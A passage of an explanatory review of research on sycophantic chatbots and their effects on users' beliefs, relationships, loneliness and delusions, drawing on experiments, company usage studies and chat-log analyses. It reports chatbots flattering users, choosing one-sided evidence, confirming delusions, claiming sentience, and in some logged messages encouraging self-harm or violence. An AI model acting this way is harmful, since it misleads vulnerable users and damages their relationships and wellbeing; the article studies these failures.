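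The three-week trial did find changes in how people saw their relationships. The flattered group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. A drop of 0.19 points is probably too small for a person to notice, but it could matter across a large share of a chatbot's users.

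Even three weeks is a short exposure for people who may use a chatbot for years. The experiments mostly asked what people felt or intended to do, and none followed participants for months to see whether they apologised or whether the relationships lasted.

### Why a careful reasoner can still go wrong

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that a flattering chatbot can mislead even a perfectly logical person. They model the user as a Bayesian reasoner, someone who updates their beliefs according to how much more likely the evidence is under one explanation than under another. The user is misled when the chatbot picks evidence to fit their guess and they take it for a fair sample.

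Suppose Omar wonders whether a new colleague dislikes him or is just busy, and thinks the two are equally likely. If the colleague dislikes him, 80% of the colleague's messages should be curt, compared with 40% if the colleague is busy. The colleague is in fact busy. Omar tells the chatbot that he suspects dislike, pastes in several months of messages, and asks it to pick out ten.

Each curt message doubles the odds of dislike (0.8/0.4), and each friendly one cuts them to a third (0.2/0.6). A fair sample would have about four curt messages and six friendly ones:

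*odds of dislike = 2⁴ × (1/3)⁶ = 16/729, or a probability of about 2%*

A flattering chatbot picks messages that look the way Omar's suspicion predicts, so eight are curt and two are friendly:

*odds of dislike = 2⁸ × (1/3)² = 256/9, or a probability of about 97%*

Every message is real, and Omar does the arithmetic correctly both times. His only mistake is assuming the sample is fair. If he knew the chatbot had chosen messages to match his suspicion, he would learn nothing from them and stay at 50%.

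Now imagine someone in the same position whose first guess is that the colleague is busy. The chatbot picks four curt messages and six friendly ones, and this person ends up seeing about a 2% chance that the colleague dislikes them. The average of that and the first person's 97% is roughly 50%, which is where both started. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that if people's guesses follow the probabilities they assign, their average belief doesn't move, even as individuals become more certain. A survey that tracked only average opinion would therefore miss the effect, no matter how many people used the chatbot. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a separate model in which an ideal Bayesian also spirals into false confidence.

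Batista and Griffiths tested their idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. Most people think of something like "numbers that go up by two", but the rule was just that all three were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and got another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1.

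| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People using the ordinary chatbot, which had no special instructions, did about as badly as people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot, and those who failed at least had a reason to doubt themselves. Among people whose chatbot was told to praise their thinking but given no instructions about sequences, 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone doesn't seem to explain the poor results.

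The experiment fits the theory well, but the theory's more direct prediction got weaker support. The difference in how often people discovered the rule with confirming and contradicting sequences was too small to rule out chance. Guessing a number rule also has much lower stakes than deciding whether to leave a marriage, and people can usually get evidence about their marriage from sources other than a chatbot.

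### Political views and self-image

The same distinction between praise and selected evidence appears in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, and validation made the conversations more enjoyable.

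If that is right, a developer could remove the compliments and leave most of the problem in place. People would enjoy the chatbot less, but it would still give them only the facts that suit them.

Rathje and colleagues also found that flattering chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The three-week trial found no such effect compared with a neutral chatbot, so this result is less certain than the one about attitudes. The studies used different topics and comparisons, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

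### People who notice the flattery

Many users notice the flattery, and many of them are just annoyed by it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users tested the chatbot by giving it deliberately bad ideas, or asked a rival chatbot the same question. One said they had learned to skip the compliments. About 8% of the discussion was about custom instructions for reducing flattery.

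Other users liked the flattery. Positive and negative sentiment each made up about 10% of the discussion, and some people dealing with trauma or isolation said the validation had helped them. These percentages are rough because they come from keyword counts. The forum also isn't a survey of ordinary users, and people who never notice the flattery have no reason to post about it.

People seem better at spotting crude flattery than mild flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) showed about 1,000 people replies ranging from critical to gushing. Trust in the chatbot rose with validation up to a point, then fell. In the *Science* study's live chats, participants were about as likely to call the flattering chatbot objective as the critical one.

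### What happens when researchers try to fix it

If people go wrong because they think the chatbot is impartial, telling them it isn't should help. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,610 people, using the flattering chatbot from the live-chat experiment. Participants saw no label, a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a line about harm to relationships and well-being.

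The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less and see it as less objective, but didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. This is hard to explain with a purely Bayesian account, since Omar would have corrected his beliefs once he knew about the selection. But the banner was only a warning that the chatbot *may* agree too much, so people might have assumed it wasn't doing so with them.

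The result doesn't prove that warnings are useless. The researchers had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. For feelings of being right, their data can't rule out a benefit of about 0.2 from the stronger warnings. The live-chat effect in the *Science* study works out to roughly 0.6 standard deviations, so even that benefit would undo only about a third of it.

Letting people choose their chatbot doesn't look promising either. The three-week trial was one of five studies, and in the last of them 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% picked the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

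The remaining option is to change how the chatbot behaves. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it could offer several perspectives or ask questions before validating the user. The number puzzle gives some reason for optimism, since people did much better when the chatbot ignored their guesses. But their confidence also fell by 57 points, which many users might not enjoy. Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and flattering ones as unbiased.

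## How often do harmful conversations happen in deployed chatbots?

The flattery experiments can't show how often real conversations go wrong, because researchers set up the conversations. Collections of bad conversations can't show it either. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, but the logs came from people in delusional spirals, so they can't show how common such spirals are.

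Measuring how often harmful conversations happen requires a sample of ordinary conversations, and the companies that run chatbots hold nearly all of those. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigations team at first searched for problems such as fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI published estimates of distress among its users in October 2025, and a study of Claude conversations followed in January 2026.

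### What the Claude study measured

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations from the consumer version of Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Suppose Priya tells a chatbot that her boyfriend has been distant. If the chatbot replies that he is definitely seeing someone else, the conversation has reality distortion potential, because the chatbot can't know this and Priya may believe it. If she keeps asking whether a good person would leave him and accepts the chatbot's verdicts, the conversation has value judgment distortion potential. If the chatbot writes the break-up message and she sends it word for word, the conversation has action distortion potential.

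The researchers measured the potential for harm because they couldn't see whether the boyfriend was cheating or what Priya really values. They compare the chatbot to a doctor, who has a lot of influence over what patients believe and which treatments they get. Whether that influence does harm depends on how the doctor uses it.

Each kind of potential is rated none, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion potential is mild if the chatbot leaves a wrong statistic uncorrected, moderate if it validates a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or makes up information. The other two scales depend more on what the user does. Action distortion potential can be severe if someone hands the chatbot many decisions in different parts of life, even if its advice suits them perfectly.

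The study also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: the user's vulnerability, their attachment to the chatbot, their dependence on it, and how far they treat it as an authority.

### Using Claude to rate Claude

To protect privacy, models rather than researchers read the sampled conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where distortion was hardly possible, such as requests for code, and those where the user had malicious intent. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one on all seven scales. If it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. Finally, it summarised the conversations so that software could group them into common patterns.

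The check against human judgment was small. One person rated 50 other conversations on the seven scales, making 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Each scale has only four levels, though, so random guessing would come within one level 62.5% of the time if all four were equally common. A difference of one level can also matter a lot, since moderate reality distortion potential was about five times as common as severe.

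In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the first filter wrongly discarded about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, though it missed fewer of the severe ones.

### What a week of conversations contained

The table gives approximate rates, based on the study and on the summary that Anthropic published with it.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
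| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

About 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) showed severe reality distortion potential. In some of them, users believed that they were prophets or that intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude told them they were right.

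In conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the most common cause was Claude validating what the user already believed. Users usually sought this validation and built on it, and most of these conversations became more distorted as they went on. Claude rarely made things up outright. Its false or overconfident claims were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, which is what Omar wanted to know about his colleague.

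The study found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). In the first group, people ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. In the second, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The study found no cases of actual value judgment distortion.

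Sharma and colleagues think these two rates are probably too low, because someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to tell the chatbot. This is plausible, but the counts could also include false alarms, because the researchers had only a handful of known cases to use in refining this part of the classifier.

The topic of the conversation made a large difference. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Health and wellness was at roughly 5%, as was society and culture. (The chart in Anthropic's summary puts relationships nearer 9.5%, and it is not clear why the two differ.)

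About 40% of the conversations were about software, which lowers the overall rate of risky conversations. If 5% of a chatbot's conversations are about relationships and 8% of those are risky, they add 0.4 percentage points to its overall rate. If 20% are about relationships, they add 1.6 points, even though the chatbot answers every question the same way. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have a much higher rate than Claude.

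### From rates to numbers of people

To show what a low rate means at scale, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day:

*100,000,000 × 0.076% = 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential*

The same chatbot would have about 300,000 conversations a day with severely vulnerable users. At the rates for actual distortion, it would also have 48,000 conversations with signs of distorted beliefs and 18,000 with signs of regretted or misguided actions, though some of these would be among the 76,000.

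The 100 million is an assumption, which the researchers call conservative given the size of ChatGPT's audience. The calculation also applies Claude's rate to a chatbot with different users and a different personality, and the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between companies. The 76,000 conversations may involve fewer than 76,000 people, since someone who believes they are a prophet may well discuss it with a chatbot several times a day.

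### Users approve of the risky conversations

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so the researchers ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 of them from late 2024 to late 2025.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held for all three kinds of distortion and across topics, so it isn't just because users rate some topics more harshly than others. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

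This fits the idea that approval-based training produces flattery, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment. People who rate conversations may not be typical users. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows which reply the user liked, or whether they would have liked a more careful reply just as much.

The researchers then tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models had the same preferences as the users. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with an invitation to give a distorting answer, such as a claim for the assistant to confirm, and kept the 360 most likely to get such an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers selected the answer that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger batches. As the batches grew, distorting answers should have become more common among those selected if the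 model rewarded them, and rarer if it penalised them.

Neither happened to any substantial degree. That is better than the raw ratings suggest, perhaps because Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. But a preference model that neither favours nor penalises these answers won't train a chatbot to stop giving them. The test was also artificial, and the model that labelled the answers sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference.

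### Is the problem growing?

In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year. It rose sharply around June 2025 but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual distortion also rose that summer, then fell towards the end of the year.

The rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any single cause. Risky topics became more popular, but that doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rates within those topics rose too. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems.

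The ratings may also have changed because Claude got better at other things. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 400 are complaints about mistakes. If a better model eliminates 300 of the complaints, the risky share rises from 5% to about 7%, even though the number of risky conversations hasn't changed. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. If so, a change in who uses or rates Claude seems more likely than the model getting worse. But one year of ratings from a self-selected group isn't enough to identify the cause.

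### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users, rather than of conversations, in three groups. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts those shares into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
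|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

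If the same shares applied to today's 1.2 billion weekly users, the numbers would be 840,000, 1.8 million and 1.8 million. They may not apply, since both the users and the model have changed. These are also weekly figures, so the number of people over a year is much higher if different people show the signs each week.

OpenAI published the estimates alongside an update to GPT-5 developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It said the update had cut undesired responses in live conversations by about 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI counts a response as undesired if it doesn't fully comply with the company's own guidelines.

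Nobody can convert these percentages into numbers of people without knowing the starting rate. A fall in poor replies from 20% to 7% is a 65% fall, and so is a fall from 1% to 0.35%. Among the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, assuming one relevant reply each, a 7% rate would leave 84,000 with a poor reply and a 0.35% rate would leave 4,200.

OpenAI also asked clinicians to judge replies to difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. This is probably the best evidence that the update helped, because it doesn't rely only on OpenAI's automated grading. Still, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

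The newer figures mostly measure how well ChatGPT does on tests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, describes short safety notes that let the chatbot consider warning signs from earlier conversations. In simulated cases spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations, they improved by 50% and 16%, respectively. The May update includes no new estimate of how many users are in distress. OpenAI has since released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, according to Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

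### Why the two sets of numbers don't compare

OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is a share of users, while the Claude figure of 0.076% is a share of conversations, so comparing them doesn't show that ChatGPT is worse than Claude. Suppose 10,000 people each have 20 conversations in a week, and 15 of those people mention suicidal plans once. That is 0.15% of the people but only 0.0075% of the conversations.

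The companies also measured different things. Reality distortion potential mainly measures what the chatbot did, whereas OpenAI's estimates describe the state the user seemed to be in. A person who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan and gets an excellent reply still counts towards the 0.15%. The closest match in the Claude study is severe vulnerability, at 1 in 300 conversations, but this also covers people in other kinds of crisis, such as an abusive relationship.

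Neither dataset shows that a chatbot harmed anyone. ChatGPT has so many users that many of them would have suicidal thoughts or psychosis even if chatbots didn't exist. People may also turn to a chatbot *because* they are in distress. The signs of actual distortion in the Claude study come closer to showing harm, since some users blamed Claude's advice for what they had done. But nobody knows what those users would have done without Claude, and finding out requires experiments or at least a comparison group.

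### False alarms

When something is very rare, even an accurate classifier can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 500 of a million users, or 0.05%, show signs of psychosis. A classifier that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 400 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. The estimated rate would then be 0.14%, almost three times the true rate, and about 71% of the flagged users would show no signs of psychosis.

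OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its system to a medical test for a rare disease. It says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It also warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers.

The Claude study has this problem too. If Opus 4.5 wrongly gave a severe rating for reality distortion potential to 1% of the 110,233 conversations that passed the first filter, those errors would account for about 1,100 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases the study reported. The real false alarm rate could be far lower than 1%, but a check on 50 conversations can't establish that, because even at a rate of 1% it would find only 0.5 false alarms on average.

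The filter also discards some real cases, and a classifier can't detect suicidal thoughts that a user never mentions, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones. The contrast between topics seems more reliable than the count of severe cases, because a false alarm rate of 1% couldn't explain why 8% of conversations about relationships were risky.

### The companies' interest in the result

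Both companies benefit if the problem looks small or seems to be shrinking. They decided what to count and when to publish, and outsiders can't check the numbers against the conversations. Two of the Claude study's four authors worked at Anthropic, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *Who's in Charge?* in 2026, but peer reviewers mostly judge a study's methods and can't recount its data.

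The numbers may still be accurate. Anthropic published the awkward finding that its users prefer risky conversations, and OpenAI published estimates that led to headlines about a mental health crisis. A more realistic worry is which accurate number gets the attention. The abstract of the Claude study reports that severe disempowerment potential occurs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But 13,172 conversations had moderate or severe action distortion potential, so the headline figure could also have been about 1 in 114.

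Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so other companies could apply them to their own chatbots. That would remove some of the differences in definition, though the results would still depend on who uses each chatbot and what for.

OpenAI has also been developing a way to find problems that nobody thought to define beforehand. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse, then work out whether the chatbot did something wrong. In these conversations, the chatbot was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models. More capable models were better at spotting real problems without raising false alarms. Sheahan doesn't estimate how common such problems are across all conversations.

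This method is good for finding errors that frustrate people, such as code that deletes their data. It seems less useful for finding flattery, since it would miss a user whose mood improves as the chatbot agrees with them. The thumbs-up ratings in the Claude study suggest that many of the riskiest conversations please users in this way.

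## Do chatbots cause emotional dependence and delusions?

Suppose Lena talks to a chatbot for three hours every night and has stopped seeing her friends. The chatbot may have replaced them, or she may have fallen out with them first and turned to the chatbot because nobody else was around. Loneliness and chatbot use could also each increase the other. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress can't distinguish between these possibilities.

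Headlines often suggest that a link between chatbot use and harm is causal. The headline of Harrison Dupré (2026), *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, says that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harms. The article says that a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* drew on existing research to link extensive use to severe outcomes.

A link like this between heavy use and loneliness can appear even if the chatbot makes no one lonelier. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 30% of the lonely people use a chatbot heavily because they have more free evenings, compared with 10% of everyone else. Of the 140 heavy users, 60 are lonely, or 43%. Of the other 860 people, 140 are lonely, or 16%. A survey would find that heavy users are more than two and a half times as likely to be lonely as other people.

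### Crises that would happen anyway

With enough users, a chatbot will have many people in crisis among them by chance. Assume that 25 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations) in a given year. The real rate varies between places and age groups, so this is only a round number for the calculation. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had this rate, and chatbots had no effect on it, the result would be:

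*1,200,000,000 × 25/100,000 = 300,000 first episodes a year*

That is about 5,800 a week among people who use ChatGPT. Even if the assumed rate is ten times too high, the total would still be 30,000 a year. Some of these people would tell the chatbot about their delusions, so journalists could find hundreds of alarming transcripts even if ChatGPT had caused none of the cases.

People have also long worked new technology into their delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues, mentions a 1919 account of patients who believed in an "influencing machine", sometimes connected by invisible wires to the patient's bed. Someone who would have believed in the wires a century ago might now believe that a chatbot has become conscious.

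But a large number of baseline cases can also hide a real effect. If chatbots raised the rate by 5%, they would cause 15,000 extra cases a year, and nobody could pick those out from the other 300,000 by reading case reports. Researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or compare rates before and after a chatbot changed.

### What OpenAI and MIT randomised

The best-known attempt to gather more than anecdotal evidence is a pair of studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports a survey of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to the chatbot aloud. The survey received 4,076 responses in November 2024. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice mode users on at least one day, and the rest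 came from randomly chosen voice mode users.

The two groups gave broadly similar survey answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, or to find it more comfortable than talking to someone face to face, but only a minority of either group felt this way. The respondents chose to answer a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, so they may not represent other users, especially since the voice mode was at first available only on phones. Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

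In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and also to a type of conversation. Some people got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology, and the rest could talk about anything.

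The researchers didn't randomise how long people talked. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. People who talked for longer did worse on all four outcomes after four weeks, even when the analysis adjusted for their starting scores. In the table, a positive coefficient means people who spent more time with the chatbot scored higher.

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily time |
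|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | 1–5 | +0.04 |

These results don't show that spending more time with the chatbot caused the harm. A participant whose relationship ends in the second week may use the chatbot more and also feel lonelier at the end of the month, and adjusting for his loneliness score from before the break-up wouldn't correct for that. To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to assign some people to use the chatbot more than others.

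The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The results of the randomised parts are less clear. The March 2025 version reports that, for a given amount of daily use, both voices left people a little less lonely and less dependent than text did, and that these advantages shrank with heavy use. But the voices also led people to use the chatbot for longer, 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. People who type to a chatbot for six minutes a day may differ from people who talk to one for six minutes, so comparing people with equal use undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. Another version, apparently later, titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended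 Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The safest reading is that neither voice nor topic made much difference to these four outcomes within a month.

Random assignment does seem to have affected whether the same participants preferred to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among people with the personal prompts, preference for humans fell by 10.3% over the month and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could choose their topic, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among people with impersonal prompts, so the season or the passage of time is less likely to explain the shift.

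This is probably the trial's best evidence that a chatbot can change whom people want to confide in. It's only a stated preference, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, and someone can become more willing to talk to a chatbot without seeing less of their friends. But the participants weren't looking for a companion, and the chatbot had no instructions to act as one. Shi and colleagues argue that many people start this way, asking for help with a tense email and ending up talking about the colleague involved. They put emotional support at about 3% of interactions with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If they are right, the people at risk include many users of ordinary chatbots as well as people who download a companion app.

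The trial provides little evidence about someone like Lena, because even its heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day and most participants scored near the bottom of the dependence scale.

### People who use chatbots as companions

People who use companion apps are in a situation closer to Lena's. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, including romantic partners and fictional heroes. The study, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, also analysed 4,664 chat sessions that 237 of the participants donated.

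Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Those who named companionship as their main reason had lower well-being, with a coefficient of −0.48, close to the −0.47 for being single in the same analysis. This link was stronger among people who used the chatbot intensively or told it a lot about themselves, but more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being.

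Companionship users also had lower well-being when Zhang and colleagues identified them from their descriptions or their chats, so the finding doesn't depend on one survey question. The extra effect of intensity and disclosure is less certain, because it was significant only for the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbot mainly for companionship, as we'd expect if lonely people seek chatbots out. But Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship use went along with better well-being among people with small social networks than among people with large ones. We'd expect that difference if the chatbots were making up for missing friends.

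The survey measured people only once, so it can't show which came first, and the researchers discuss both directions. The university's publicity was less careful and described changes the survey didn't measure. Stanford (2026) reported that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", and quoted one of the researchers, Diyi Yang, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

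*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people used chatbots socially more often, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, the influence seemed to run the other way. People who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't significantly predict feeling less connected.

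Folk and Dunn suggest that easy but shallow conversations with AI may crowd out more rewarding ones with people, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. This could be right, but if chatbots were replacing people on a large scale, the broader measure should probably have shown it. Something else, such as moving to a new city, could also increase both chatbot use and loneliness. The study makes it more plausible that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, but it doesn't show how much of the loneliness chatbots cause.

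### Studies that find benefits

Chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a while. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, a summary on a wellness app's website, Moen (2026) describes five studies by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. In one week-long study of 922 people, those who talked to a companion chatbot were less lonely afterwards than a control group on four of the seven days. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than how capable the chatbot was. The researchers measured loneliness right after sessions of about 15 minutes, when a pleasant conversation should help most.

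Some people may benefit for longer. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which people who used the companion app Replika were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months. They also had less social anxiety. The comparison group also had support, through access to counselling and health education. But participants knew whether they had the chatbot, so those who did might have reported less loneliness because they expected it to help.

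Other controlled studies are less encouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships compared with a control group. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, but the study did not randomly assign how humanlike it seemed to them. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a 2026 study in which texting a randomly chosen stranger helped with loneliness more than talking to a highly supportive chatbot.

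That comparison matters because a chatbot can be better than an evening alone but worse than an evening with someone else. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports a mixed result of this kind. To detect both the relief and the lost friendships, a survey has to ask users how they feel and how often they see friends. The relief may be worth a lot to someone who has nobody to call.

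Moen also describes a study of 1,200 Chinese college students in which feeling supported by chatbots predicted less loneliness about eight weeks later. It also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The benefit was significant only among students who already had strong support from other people. If this holds elsewhere, the average effect will look fairly harmless because most users have good social lives.

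### Chat logs from people who became delusional

Delusions are much harder to study in a trial, because they are rare and nobody can ethically try to cause them. Moore and colleagues instead studied 19 people who had apparently already been badly harmed by their chatbot use. Some volunteered through a survey that the researchers publicised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, an organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, and several had appeared in news stories.

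The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. About half of the participants discussed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and one tried to found a church. The researchers defined 28 behaviours and used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to check every message for them.

The chatbots often reinforced these beliefs, so it is hard to argue that the users merely misread neutral replies. The chatbots attributed grand importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient.

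Users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of these messages, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. They discouraged violence after only 16.7% of the 82 messages about harming others. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 17% in one passage and 33% elsewhere.

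Some of the percentages are less alarming than they seem. The sycophancy figure of over 70% includes any reply that summarises what the user said to show understanding. Such summaries appear in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages, and good therapists use them too. The automated labels were also imperfect. In a check on 560 messages, the model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, and when two researchers read all 133 messages flagged for violent thoughts, they found such thoughts in only 82.

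The sample can't establish how common delusional spirals are or whether chatbots caused them, because the researchers dropped logs without evidence of delusions and had none from heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots also called those users' ideas historic in 37.5% of messages, something else would have to explain why only some users became delusional.

The same problem affects the finding that conversations went on for more than twice as long after romantic messages. The messages may have kept people talking, or people may be more likely to express romantic interest in conversations that were going to be long anyway.

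### Testing the chatbot's side

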